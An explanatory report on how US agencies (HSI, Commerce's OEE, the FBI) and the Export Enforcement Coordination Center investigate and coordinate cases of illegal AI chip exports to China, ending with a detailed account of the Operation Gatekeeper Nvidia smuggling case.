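# Homeland Security Investigations and the Export Enforcement Coordination Center in AI Chip Cases

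## The agencies that investigate illegal AI chip exports and their powers

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful chips for training and running AI models, chiefly to keep them out of China. The FBI, Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) and the Office of Export Enforcement (OEE) can all investigate people who break those restrictions. HSI is the criminal investigative arm of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which is part of the Department of Homeland Security. OEE is part of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, and writes and enforces the controls on them. Because their jurisdictions overlap, the three agencies can each open a separate investigation into the same shipment of smuggled servers. Since 2010, an interagency body run by HSI, the Export Enforcement Coordination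 Center, has been responsible for identifying such overlaps.

### What makes a chip export illegal

The controls are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the BIS rules on which items, destinations and users need an export license. In October 2022, BIS began requiring a license for advanced computing chips going anywhere in China. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes how BIS tightened the controls in November 2023 by adjusting the performance measures that decide whether a chip is restricted and by extending the license requirement to Chinese companies' operations elsewhere. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated in May that the requirement covers these operations. A supplier needs a license to provide restricted chips to a company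 whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the company operates in, say, Singapore.

As of December 2026 that requirement stands, alongside license requirements for shipments to China and to several other groups of countries. Since January, under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials have reviewed applications to ship chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming denial. One condition in the Federal Register is that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States. BIS then widened the controls with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which it filed on November 16 and put into force on November 19. The rule adds a license requirement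 for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-headquartered companies, and rescinds a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 that BIS never enforced. To control remote use, it also requires a license for chips that the exporter knows will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies from China, Macau or the embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing capacity. The rules had not previously covered renting out chips that stayed abroad, because BIS had held since 2009 that providing cloud computing was not subject to the EAR, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*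 (2026) explains.

Because the rules change so often, an investigator has to know what the law was on the day the goods left. In 2024, nobody needed a license to sell restricted chips to a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent if the chips stayed in Malaysia. A case over such a sale would have to show that the chips were only passing through Malaysia on their way to China (transshipment) and that the seller knew it.

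Prosecutors usually charge a violation of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), smuggling, or both. ECRA, the 2018 law that authorizes controls on dual-use exports, makes it unlawful to violate the EAR or a license, or to attempt, conspire in or cause a violation (50 U.S.C. 4819). A willful violation carries up to 20 years in prison. Smuggling goods out of the country, under 18 U.S.C. 554, carries up to 10 years. The smuggling statute applies to anyone who "fraudulently or knowingly" exports goods contrary to any US law or regulation. It also applies to anyone who buys, sells, hides or helps move goods before export, knowing they are meant to be exported illegally, so a middleman who never ships anything can be guilty.

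The smuggling statute has no list of forbidden goods. It covers exports that violate another law, which in an ordinary chip case is the EAR. If the chip needed no license, the ECRA charge fails, and so does the smuggling charge unless the shipment violated some other law, for instance through a false export filing.

### HSI

HSI's role in chip cases comes from customs law. ICE inherited the investigators of the old US Customs Service in 2003, and HSI was formed within ICE in 2010. In *Counter-Proliferation Investigations*, its account of this work, ICE claims authority to investigate violations of all US export control laws, including ECRA and the EAR. Section 1761 of ECRA (*Enforcement*, 50 U.S.C. 4820) provides that nothing in the act limits the enforcement authorities of the Department of Homeland Security.

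Export enforcement is a small part of HSI's mission, which also includes drug smuggling, human trafficking, money laundering, commercial fraud and child exploitation. This breadth is of some help in chip cases, because a smuggling ring that invents customers and moves money through shell companies commits several of the crimes HSI already investigates.

HSI's most distinctive power is the border search. At the border, an agent can open someone else's crate without the warrant and probable cause ordinarily required inside the country. *Defending the "Higher Walls"* (Bartlett and Poling, 2015), a law review article by two export lawyers, one of them a former federal prosecutor of such cases, traces the doctrine to the Supreme Court's 1977 decision in *United States v. Ramsey*. The Court said there that the rule was as old as the Fourth Amendment. An HSI agent who doubts the paperwork on a pallet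 of servers can therefore open it at the airport, but the power is of little use once the plane has left.

HSI also has long experience of undercover work. In one case that Bartlett and Poling recount, its agents lured an Iranian arms dealer out of Iran and arrested him. HSI has staff abroad too, which matters when the buyer, the warehouse and the bank records are all in Southeast Asia. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, counted 70 ICE offices in 47 countries. That count is only a rough guide to how much export work is done abroad. According to *Export Controls* (2012), the ICE agents GAO met in Abu Dhabi spent much of their time on visa security and less on exports. Agents also need the host government's agreement to investigate abroad.

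In the United States, HSI's field agents can call on its Counterproliferation Mission Center in Huntsville, Alabama. The center's federal employees and contractors develop leads, support cases and train agents in export work. This help is probably more useful to HSI than another legal power would be, because its agents may come to export cases from drug or immigration squads.

### OEE

OEE's special agents investigate only export violations. For decades, their powers came from the Export Administration Act of 1979, a temporary law that Congress repeatedly allowed to lapse. During the lapses, the agents worked as deputized US marshals. A 2010 law on Iran sanctions made their police powers permanent. ECRA replaced most of the old act in 2018, and its section 1761 now authorizes the Secretary of Commerce, acting through these agents, to investigate in the United States and abroad, issue subpoenas,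 conduct searches and seizures, execute warrants and make arrests.

OEE mostly contributes knowledge to a joint case. New agents spend thirteen weeks at the federal law enforcement academy and at least a year training on the job, much of it on the regulations. They also work for the same bureau as the licensing officers, who make the license determination, the official finding on whether a given item needed a license for a given destination on a given date. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2006), OEE agents sent their requests directly to Commerce's licensing officers, while ICE agents went through an ICE office called the Exodus Command Center, and FBI agents used either route.

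OEE sometimes received incorrect license determinations despite being close to the licensing officers. In one case GAO described, OEE agents carried out search warrants after a determination that some equipment was controlled for missile technology. Commerce then decided that the equipment needed no license, and the case was closed. Outsiders can rarely check such determinations because section 1761 bars public disclosure of license determinations and investigative evidence unless the Secretary decides that release is in the national interest.

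OEE can also pursue administrative cases, which HSI and the FBI cannot. In these cases, BIS imposes the penalty itself, without a criminal court, and generally does not have to prove intent. Fines are the mildest penalty. A temporary denial order, which lasts 180 days and is renewable, bars a company from exporting or receiving US goods. BIS can also put a foreign company on its Entity List, so that anyone supplying it with the specified goods needs a license. Bartlett and Poling observe that the government can list a company much more easily than the company can get off the list.

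These measures apply even to a buyer in Shenzhen whom American agents cannot arrest. But a buyer can easily evade them by using a new company name, and in September 2025 BIS wrote a rule to extend its end-user controls to the affiliates of certain listed companies. BIS has since suspended the rule, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until January 10, 2027.

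### The FBI

The FBI can investigate any federal crime that Congress has not assigned exclusively to another agency. It also has a narrower but stronger mandate over export violations that bear on foreign counterintelligence, the effort to detect and thwart foreign spying. That mandate clearly covers a broker who buys chips for a Chinese military institute, but the FBI may have only a mild interest in one who sells to any paying customer. Robert Mueller, then the FBI's director, told a BIS conference in 2012 that the bureau was primarily interested in exports with a national security connection.

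The FBI is both a police force and a member of the US intelligence community, so it alone among the three agencies can use surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which allows a secret court to approve wiretaps and searches aimed at foreign powers and their agents. OEE agents must ask the FBI for help to get such a warrant. FISA surveillance would be hard to obtain against a smuggler with no tie to a foreign government, so its value in chip cases depends heavily on who the customer is. The FBI also has wider access to classified information, which may let investigators identify a front company long before they could from customs records.

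### Which powers each agency holds

GAO's 2012 report included a table of the three agencies' investigative tools, and its notes show that OEE's powers then lagged behind those of the other two. OEE could run short undercover operations but could not operate its own front companies. It was asking Congress for more authority for undercover work, overseas investigations, wiretaps and forfeiture (the taking of property connected with a crime). This report's table covers the same five tools and shows OEE's 2012 powers beside the text of ECRA. It also adds FISA surveillance and administrative penalties.

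| Power | OEE in 2012 (history) | OEE under ECRA | HSI | FBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undercover operations | Short operations, no front companies | Yes, front companies included | Yes | Yes |
| Border searches without a warrant | No | Doubtful: may search and seize controlled goods, but the text does not mention warrants | Yes | No |
| Criminal wiretaps | No | Apparently yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overseas investigations | License checks and boycott cases only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
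| Forfeiture | No | May forfeit what it seizes; no stated access to a forfeiture fund | Yes | Yes |
| FISA surveillance | No | No | No | Yes |
| Administrative export penalties | Yes, through BIS | Yes, through BIS | No | No |

ECRA closed most of the gap. OEE may now set up companies for undercover work, bank the money they handle and use the proceeds to cover the operation's costs. It apparently gained wiretap authority too, though Congress made that change in section 1761 by amending 18 U.S.C. 2516, the statute on who may seek a criminal wiretap and for which crimes. OEE seems to have got only part of what it wanted on forfeiture. Accounts from before 2018 that describe OEE as unable to investigate abroad, or as severely limited in undercover work, are out of date on the law but may still be right about what the office can do in practice.

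### The 1985 division between Customs and Commerce

Congress deliberately limited OEE's powers abroad. In the early 1980s the Customs Service and the Commerce Department both enforced the Export Administration Act, and in 1985 Congress amended it to separate their roles. The committee report on the final bill gave Customs "primary enforcement responsibility" overseas. Commerce kept three jobs there: checking buyers before granting a license, verifying shipments after delivery, and investigating breaches of the rules against joining foreign boycotts. The U.S. Code (2017) still listed those jobs in the act's enforcement section.

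An official notice in October 1985 set working rules for dividing investigations between Commerce and Customs. Either agency could open a case, alone or jointly, but Commerce was to concentrate on evasion inside the United States. If Commerce found evidence of wrongdoing abroad, it had to tell Customs promptly, and Customs would pursue the foreign side. A 1993 agreement between the agencies directed them to work together when both were investigating the same target for the same or related violations.

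ECRA repealed most of the 1979 act, including its limits on Commerce's overseas work, and gave Commerce express authority to investigate outside the United States. It also left Homeland Security's powers intact, so both agencies may now pursue a chip smuggler abroad, and the statute gives neither the lead. It is less clear whether the 1993 agreement still applies. GAO considered it outdated in 2006 because the departments had not revised it after Customs' investigators moved to Homeland Security. In any case, an agreement between agencies could not take away a power that Congress later granted. HSI's advantage overseas today is practical rather than legal, and comes from having offices there.

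### Inspectors, auditors and prosecutors

Many cases start with Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which is also part of Homeland Security but does not run the cases. CBP inspects outgoing cargo at ports and can detain or seize it. GAO reported in 2012 that almost 3 million shipments left the country each month. Officers can inspect few of them, so they rely on software that scores each shipment for risk. CBP told GAO that it referred most export seizures to ICE, so HSI sees many leads first.

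The Defense Criminal Investigative Service (DCIS), the investigative arm of the Defense Department's inspector general, joins some chip cases. It usually investigates crime involving the military and its contracts. ICE lists a 2024 case in which DCIS, HSI, the FBI and three other agencies investigated a man accused of sending military drawings to China while selling Chinese-made magnets to the Pentagon.

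Only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges in these cases. The local US Attorney's Office prosecutes them in consultation with the department's National Security Division. Prosecutors told GAO in 2006 that intent was hard to prove, especially when the exporter had never needed to apply for a license and so had left no application to use as evidence.

### Why the overlap helps and where it hurts

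No agency holds every power in the table, and a difficult chip case may call for most of them. HSI can search the shipment at the airport, OEE can establish that its contents needed a license, and the FBI may already know who the recipient is. If US agents cannot reach the buyer, BIS can still cut off its supplies. Bartlett and Poling opposed merging OEE's agents into Homeland Security because they thought these complementary strengths justified the confusion of having separate agencies.

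However, this confusion can lead one agency to damage another's investigation, which officials call "blue on blue." GAO's 2006 report describes a case in which the FBI arrested an exporter and held goods worth $500,000 without coordinating with OEE or ICE. The FBI had consulted the National Security Agency, which judged the item a high risk to national security but had no authority over licensing. Commerce, the licensing authority, found that the item needed no license, and no criminal charges followed. OEE could have warned the FBI of this problem before the arrest.

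The agencies can conflict even when they communicate well, because they may want different things from the same suspect. HSI and OEE generally work toward a seizure and a conviction. The FBI may prefer to leave a smuggling network running for a while to learn how it operates and who directs it, and Bartlett and Poling report that this causes friction in joint cases. An early arrest may catch a freight forwarder and alert everyone above him, while each additional month of surveillance may let more chips reach China, where they cannot be recovered. ECRA requires the agencies to exchange enforcement information, but only to the extent consistent with protecting sources and methods, and the FBI can have good reason to invoke that exception for a network it is still watching.

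## How the Export Enforcement Coordination Center handles overlapping investigations

The center's everyday work is what officials call deconfliction. When an agent takes an interest in a suspect, staff from other agencies check whether anyone else is already investigating the same person, company or shipment. The center can also hear a dispute between two agencies over the same target, but it cannot order either of them to give way.

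### Origins

In 2006, GAO found that the agencies had trouble coordinating investigations and agreeing on how to proceed. Not all of them had coordination agreements with one another, and cooperation often depended on relationships between individual agents. GAO recommended a joint task force to find better ways to coordinate. ICE set up a network of 15 coordination groups, ten in its domestic offices and five abroad. The Justice Department appointed a national coordinator for export control cases, and the FBI, ICE and OEE formed a task force in 2007 whose results are classified. GAO marked the recommendation as implemented.

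Investigations still overlapped, and on November 9, 2010, President Obama ordered the creation of the center in Executive Order 13558, published in the Federal Register as *Export Enforcement Coordination Center* (2010). ICE announced the center's opening, nine months behind schedule, in March 2012 in *New federal interagency enforcement center opens* (2012). GAO said the opening was delayed because the building was late and the agencies had difficulty agreeing on a concept of operations, the document describing how the center would work. By the opening, they had settled a general version and were still writing the detailed procedures. Neither document appears to be public, so much of what outsiders know about the center's methods comes from the order and from interviews that officials gave in its first few years.

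### Structure and functions

Under the order, a senior Homeland Security official directs the center, with one deputy from Commerce and one from Justice. According to ICE, the director comes from HSI and the deputies from OEE and the FBI, so the three main investigating agencies are all represented in the leadership. The Director of National Intelligence designates a liaison to the intelligence agencies. Homeland Security pays the running costs, to the extent that Congress funds them. The order encourages the other departments to lend staff without charge but does not require it.

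Reuters' *New anti-smuggling center uncovers internal surprises* (2013) reported 18 participating agencies. ICE's undated web page gives 24, and its entry in a government data catalog, *Export Enforcement Coordination Center* (2025), gives 25 as of September 2025. CBP and DCIS have taken part since the center opened, so it can check a chip case against more than the three main investigators' files.

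The order gives the center five functions:

- to be the main forum in which agencies coordinate export enforcement, and to identify and resolve conflicts between their cases "that have not been otherwise resolved"
- to pass information about possible violations between law enforcement and the intelligence agencies
- to be a primary point of contact between investigators and the agencies that issue export licenses
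- to coordinate the agencies' outreach to the public about export controls
- to set up government-wide statistics on criminal and administrative export cases.

ICE counted 505 export arrests in fiscal 2010 and OEE counted 22, but ICE's total included arrests involving military goods, which OEE does not handle, and GAO warned that the two agencies had probably counted some of the same cases. Without joint statistics, nobody outside the government can tell how many separate investigations there are or how many overlap.

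### How a deconfliction check works

A hypothetical case shows how a check might work. Larkfield Systems, a reseller in California, buys servers containing Nvidia chips and ships them to a new company in Malaysia. HSI agents are watching Larkfield because its shipping papers look false. An OEE agent, unaware of HSI's investigation, opens a case because the Malaysian company seems to have no business of its own.

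The OEE agent sends the center the names of the company and its owner, and a phone number. Liaisons from HSI, the FBI and other agencies search their agencies' records. The HSI liaison finds the open investigation, and the FBI liaison finds the phone number in an old file about somebody else. The center reports both matches, and the agents discuss how to proceed. They could merge the cases, so that OEE obtains the license determination while HSI prepares to open the next shipment. They could divide the work, so that HSI pursues the buyer abroad while OEE investigates the seller in the United States. OEE could also wait until HSI has finished.

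Public evidence supports some of these steps better than others.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| An agent submits names and other details | Documented. Reuters reported that the center compares names and data such as phone numbers. How early agents submit them is unknown. |
| Liaisons search their own agencies' records | Documented as of 2015 by Bartlett and Poling. That it still works this way is an inference. |
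| The center reports a match | Documented by Reuters. How much detail the agent receives is unknown. |
| The agencies merge their cases | Documented by Reuters in a case that the FBI and Commerce pursued together. |
| The agencies divide the work | Inferred from their different powers. |
| One agency defers to another | Documented by Reuters in a case where Commerce called off an inspection. |
| The center hears a dispute the agents could not settle | The order provides for it, but no public account of such a hearing seems to exist. |

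It is also unclear whether agents have to submit every case. Section 5(c) of the order tells agencies to keep investigating "with coordination through the Center," which sounds like a duty, but the order sets no deadline or penalty. Bartlett and Poling think the center is most valuable when it catches a conflict early. If OEE submitted Larkfield's name only just before an arrest, the check might still keep the two agencies from interfering with each other, but they would already have spent months duplicating work.

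Secrecy complicates matters further, especially when the match is in an FBI counterintelligence file. In 2012, GAO found that 37 of OEE's 95 investigators lacked the high-level clearance that some export cases require. None of OEE's field offices had its own secure data network, and about half of ICE's lacked secure facilities. OEE was then working to get its remaining agents cleared and expected to install the networks that year, so these figures are probably out of date. If an agent lacks the right clearance, a liaison might still have to warn the agent off a suspect without explaining why.

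### Why the center can broker but not command

The order leaves most conflicts to the agencies, because the center has authority to resolve only those "not otherwise resolved." Its power over the remaining disputes is weak. Under section 5(c), the order does not give "exclusive or primary investigative authority to any agency," and another clause preserves every department's existing legal powers. The director may direct the center's work, but not the investigations of the FBI or OEE.

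If HSI and OEE both insisted on pursuing Larkfield, the director could bring them together and propose a solution, but could not take the case away from either. The dispute would presumably go up to their superiors, or to the federal prosecutor, who has leverage over agents who want a conviction.

According to Bartlett and Poling, section 5(c) was a response to fears that the center would erode the authority of other law enforcement agencies. Those fears are understandable because HSI runs the center and is also a party to many of the disputes that might come before it, so a stronger center could have meant a stronger HSI.

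The same rivalry led to an argument over whether the center would be "the" point of contact for law enforcement and the intelligence agencies or only "a" point of contact. The order makes it "the primary forum" for coordination but only "a conduit" to the intelligence agencies and "a primary point of contact" with licensing officials. HSI's parent agency, ICE, later blurred this distinction. Its archived web page, *Export Enforcement Coordination Center*, purports to list the functions in the order but calls the center "the primary point of contact" with the licensing agencies.

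The executive order that created the center lets agents take questions straight to Commerce's licensing officers. This matters most to OEE, whose agents have long done so. If the center were the only channel, they might have to ask an HSI-run office for access to colleagues in their own bureau. However, because agents can bypass the center, it may never learn about a case from a licensing request and has to rely on them to submit their targets.

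### What the match rates show

A White House official told Reuters that 60% of the center's checks in its first year turned up another investigation or a relevant record, a result the official called "a shocker." In a July 2014 speech that Bartlett and Poling quote, White House chief of staff Denis McDonough said that in 57% of new cases, another agency was already working on the lead or had useful information. Bartlett and Poling describe the earlier 60% as the rate for checks on an FBI target, but in the Reuters story it covers the center's checks in general. No newer rate seems to be public.

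These figures strongly suggest that the agencies held scattered information about the same people. Vincent Lisi, then a deputy assistant director of the FBI, told Reuters that nobody had expected so many matches. The figures are a poor measure of how often investigations conflict, because a match can be anything from a full parallel investigation to a file with one relevant email address. In the Larkfield example, HSI's open case and the FBI's old phone number would both count as matches, but only HSI's case could lead to a conflict.

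Officials did not publish the number of checks or the share of matches that needed action. The rate also depends on which cases agents choose to submit and how thoroughly the liaisons search. A fall from 60% to 30% could mean that the agencies had stopped duplicating each other's work or that the liaisons had become overworked.

### Documented conflicts

One case that officials described to Reuters in March 2013 is an example of a useful match. FBI counterespionage agents had spent years investigating an American suspected of smuggling aerospace components to China. Late in 2012, the center warned them that agents from elsewhere in the government were about to arrest him. Lisi said the FBI had joined forces with Commerce, which resulted in a stronger case.

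In another case, OEE agents were preparing to inspect an Asian port when the center's director, Craig Healy, sent an urgent text message to Douglas Hassebrock, the senior law enforcement official at Commerce, asking that the agents stand down. One of the companies involved did not know that Homeland Security was investigating it, and the inspection could have alerted it. Hassebrock stopped the inspection at once, and told Reuters that this would previously have taken "multiple bureaucratic steps." The center also kept Pentagon officials from wasting time on a suspected smuggler of night-vision equipment who was in fact an undercover Homeland Security agent.

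Officials chose these examples to mark the center's first anniversary and had little reason to mention its failures. But the cases are specific enough to show that the checks found real conflicts and that at least some agents acted on the warnings.

Bartlett and Poling mention a dispute that is harder to fit into the center's design because two agencies had offices on both sides. The Chicago offices of Homeland Security and OEE were at odds with the Boston offices of Homeland Security, OEE and the FBI. In such a dispute, the liaison who is supposed to speak for HSI cannot do much until HSI decides which of its own offices to back. The source was Poling, the former prosecutor, and the article gives neither a date nor an outcome, so it is uncertain whether the center was involved or even existed yet.

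### Criticism of the center's design

Several officials told Bartlett and Poling that the center had significantly improved the handling of disputes. In 2015, however, the two lawyers doubted that Homeland Security had enough money to staff it properly. They also found that law enforcement and intelligence databases had not been integrated into the center, so it depended on liaisons asking around inside their own agencies. They considered this inefficient. A search could also fail if the liaison lacked access or wasn't thorough.

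They also complained that investigators assigned to the center saw themselves as FBI or BIS staff first and acted only as liaisons to their home agencies. Finally, the center had no statutory authority or funding of its own, so it relied on independent agencies' willingness to settle their conflicts.

Hassebrock, then OEE's director, took a more relaxed view in a January 2015 email to Poling. Hassebrock called the center "a great forum to deconflict issues" but thought it more important for agents to build close relationships so they could deal sensibly with any conflicts. In Hassebrock's experience as director, the confusion attributed to having so many agencies had "just not been an issue."

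This only partly answers the criticism, because reliance on personal relationships was one of the weaknesses GAO had identified in 2006. An OEE agent in California may get on well with the local HSI office and still not know that HSI agents in Houston are watching the same reseller. Only a systematic check is likely to reveal that. Hassebrock's argument is stronger for what happens after a match, because the center cannot impose a solution and the agents have to find one. The Asian port case needed both the check and the relationships. The center spotted the conflict, and its director could reach the right person by text message.

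It is unclear how much of the 2015 criticism still applies, because the agencies may have connected their databases since then without announcing it. Connecting them would not change the executive order, which does not give the director power over another agency's agents.

### Delays in license determinations

Even when the agencies know about each other's cases, they may have to wait to find out whether a crime has occurred. ICE's Exodus Command Center aimed to get an initial license determination within 3 days. This determination was supposed to be enough to support seizing an item or opening an investigation. The center allowed 45 days for a determination needed before trial, such as for a search warrant, and 30 days for one to be used at trial.

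GAO published the actual times for dual-use goods, which include AI chips:

| Fiscal year | Initial determination (goal: 3 days) | Pre-trial determination (goal: 45 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 19 days | 10 days |
| 2008 | 19 days | 18 days |
| 2009 | 23 days | 29 days |
| 2010 | 30 days | 81 days |

The table is somewhat unfair to Commerce, which had no part in setting the goals. Its officials told GAO that they did a more thorough initial review, for which they had their own goal of 30 days. The figures also leave out requests that OEE's agents made directly to licensing officers. GAO separately recorded Commerce's claim that its determinations averaged 23 days in fiscal 2009, against a limit of 35. By fiscal 2011, Commerce had stopped tracking response times because it believed it was generally prompt.

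However, an HSI agent often has to decide whether to hold a pallet of servers before its flight leaves, and a 30-day wait is no use if that flight is tomorrow. A well-known Nvidia model should be quicker to assess than an obscure machine part because its performance is public. It will probably be harder to establish who the customer really is and which rule applied on the day of shipment.

In 2012, GAO doubted that the center could shorten these waits, even though it serves as a contact point with licensing officials. The delays arose mainly inside the licensing agencies and might be outside the center's mission. GAO recommended that the departments agree on common time limits, and Commerce, State and Homeland Security accepted. It is not publicly known whether determinations have become faster since then.

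### Coordination outside the center

Much of the practical cooperation happens in local task forces. The Justice Department began encouraging them in 2007, and by 2012 almost 20 US Attorneys' Offices had created one. GAO visited task forces in Baltimore, Los Angeles and San Francisco. In Baltimore, ICE provided office space where agents from different agencies worked side by side on the same cases. The Los Angeles task force had more than 80 members from 17 federal agencies, which shared information from their databases to avoid requesting the same license determination twice. The San Francisco task force, which the FBI had formed in 2004, concentrated on joint visits to companies and universities. The FBI's San Jose office had a goal of conducting 90% of its export investigations jointly with ICE and Commerce.

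Task force agents can work in person to plan a search and settle a disagreement before it becomes a formal conflict, which the center cannot do from its offices in Northern Virginia. But the task forces were voluntary, and GAO found that their success depended mainly on local personalities and culture. Chicago and Dallas had export agents from several agencies but no task force. A local group also has no particular reason to know what agents in another city are doing, so it complements the center's checks but does not replace them.

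In 2023, the Justice and Commerce departments created the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which brings prosecutors and investigators together to stop hostile states from acquiring advanced American technology. Future of Life Institute lists it among the ways Commerce's export enforcement staff work with other agencies. That May, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Control Enforcement Efforts Get Boost with Cooperation Pledge*, the strike force announced criminal charges over exports involving China, Russia and Iran. It exists to produce cases, while the center mainly keeps existing cases from interfering with each other. The strike force's current status is unclear. A November joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) promoting their record against chip smugglers mentions neither the strike force nor the center, but this is weak evidence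 because a press statement need not list every body involved.

The statement describes a case that moved from Commerce to Justice. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, in 2024, and Commerce agents visited the company in June 2025. Justice then took the lead in the criminal investigation. The departments present this as good teamwork.

CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (December 3, 2026) gives a less flattering account of such transfers. According to the passages quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), dozens of Commerce investigations into Nvidia chips reaching China virtually stopped in 2025, and investigators became so frustrated by interference from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others that they began sending cases to the FBI.

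If that account is right, the investigators were using the overlap between agencies to get around an obstacle in their own agency. A deconfliction check would have helped them little, because it can show that Commerce has an open case without showing that the case has stalled. It could even do harm if HSI or the FBI saw the match and held back out of courtesy.

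## Who did what in the Nvidia chip smuggling cases

Commerce's agents did most of the documented fieldwork in Operation Gatekeeper, which federal prosecutors in Houston announced on December 8, 2025. By then, one businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty, and prosecutors had charged two others, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, over Nvidia chips bound for China. Commerce's Office of Export Enforcement (OEE), HSI and the FBI all took part, and sworn statements by two agents show who carried out many of the steps. The public record is thinner for the other chip smuggling cases of 2025 and 2026, where the main evidence is usually a press release that names the agencies involved.

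### Operation Gatekeeper

Hsu founded his Texas company, Hao Global, in 2014. The local outlet Covering Katy News reported that the company was inactive until October 2024, when Hsu began buying chips from a vacant office suite. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips by May 2025.

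The Wire China, working from the plea agreement and other court papers, identified the supplier as Lenovo, which sells Nvidia hardware to other businesses. Hsu first ordered 60 baseboards, circuit boards that each hold up to eight chips, for $10.8 million. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that the chips were for an American user, but the buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier flew the chips from New York to Singapore and on to Hong Kong without trouble. Lenovo said that Hsu had deceived it, and the court papers do not suggest that it took part in the smuggling.

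The second order was for 300 baseboards at $55.6 million. The real customer was Fortune Global, a logistics company in Hong Kong, though Hsu named an AI company in Thailand. On February 24, 2025, in Atlanta, Commerce agents stopped the first 32 baseboards, worth about $6 million at the order's average price. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* reported that the shipment had "incorrect and misclassified shipping information." CBP may have flagged the shipping papers first, but the published accounts credit only Commerce.

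Hsu then switched to warehouses around New York. Two OEE agents described what happened there in affidavits supporting the charges, Fox (2025) in the *Criminal Complaint* against Yuan and O'Neill (2025) in the *Criminal Complaint* against Gong. Both complaints call OEE's agents "BIS agents."

Gong, who owned a technology company in Brooklyn, allegedly hired the crews that disguised the chips. O'Neill quotes messages in which Gong told workers when to go to a warehouse in Secaucus, New Jersey. They were sent in a group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses." The workers covered Nvidia's labels with ones reading "SANDKYAN," apparently an invented brand. One worker told agents that Gong never explained the relabeling, but that the worker had heard in videos that such products could not be exported to China and suspected "it was not a good thing."

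Agents found the next stage of the scheme in CBP's electronic system for export filings. From March 12, a New York shipping company had been declaring that its shipments of "adapters" to an air freight facility near Toronto needed no license. The agents also found a bill of lading for three pallets of "adapter groups" consigned to the Hong Kong logistics company. They believe these were Nvidia chips.

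On May 10, 2025, a representative of the company leasing the New Jersey warehouse told agents that 14 pallets were there and 26 more were on the way. Neither affidavit identifies the agency that conducted the interview. Two days later, an undercover agent, apparently from BIS, went to the warehouse and asked a worker in Mandarin why he was changing the labels. The worker said it was for "export purposes." On May 13, BIS moved the goods to a warehouse under government control.

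The smugglers thought the undercover agent had stolen the goods, and one offered the agent $1 million to return them if inspectors could check them first. Yuan ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, and at least four of the six inspectors worked for it. Fox alleges that Yuan organized the inspection and agreed to tell the inspectors not to mention China. On May 27, undercover agents watched the inspectors open the boxes and compare the contents with photographs of relabeled Nvidia boards. The money then arrived in a Houston bank account that the US government had set up. When three trucks came for the cargo the next morning, BIS agents openly detained it. Fox values the cargo at about $30.3 million.

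It is unclear which agency opened the bank account. OEE could have done so under ECRA, but HSI or the FBI may have provided it.

The suspects were confused about the agencies too. After the trucks left empty, one of Yuan's colleagues suggested what an inspector should say "if DHS reaches out," meaning the Department of Homeland Security. BIS sent a detention notice on June 3, and the suspects began preparing a false account of who owned the chips. One of their documents described a Colorado company in the supposed chain of ownership as a shell that "cannot stand up to in-depth scrutiny by BIS." In a voice message, Yuan allegedly worried that the changes to the paperwork would look obvious. Messages like these probably help prosecutors prove willfulness more than the false labels do.

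Meanwhile, an employee of Yuan's company who was cooperating with investigators told them about another 85 chips, older A100s, in its Virginia office. Agents tracked the chips to a logistics warehouse in New Jersey. BIS agents visited on June 3 and found them labeled as "contactor controllers," with papers listing Germany as the destination. After the visit, the destination changed to Taiwan. BIS told the freight forwarder on June 6 that it was detaining the shipment, which was worth about $663,000.

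### Charges, pleas and the $160 million figure

Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025, to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Hsu agreed to cooperate and faced up to 10 years in prison at a sentencing scheduled for February 18, 2026. Agents arrested Yuan on November 28, 2025, and Gong on December 3. Prosecutors charged Yuan with conspiring to violate ECRA and Gong with conspiring to smuggle. The Wire China reported in early 2026 that both had pleaded not guilty and faced a jury trial in Houston, so the claims against them remain allegations.

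The $160 million covers everything Hsu bought or tried to buy. Hao Global paid about $53 million, and prosecutors estimated that chips worth about $50 million reached China. Some of the pallets BIS detained in New Jersey came from a retailer in Massachusetts, so not all of the detained goods were Hsu's.

On the day prosecutors announced the case, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to China. His statement did not legalize the earlier exports, though it made the prosecution look odd. Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis told CyberScoop that the Justice Department still had to enforce the laws "as they existed."

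### What HSI and the FBI did in Gatekeeper

The Justice Department credits the investigation to OEE's Dallas field office, HSI Dallas, and the FBI's New York and Washington field offices. But BIS is the only agency named in the affidavits as conducting a particular seizure, visit or undercover meeting. Fox lists HSI among the sources of information for the affidavit and describes HSI and the FBI as fellow investigators, but doesn't tie either to a specific step.

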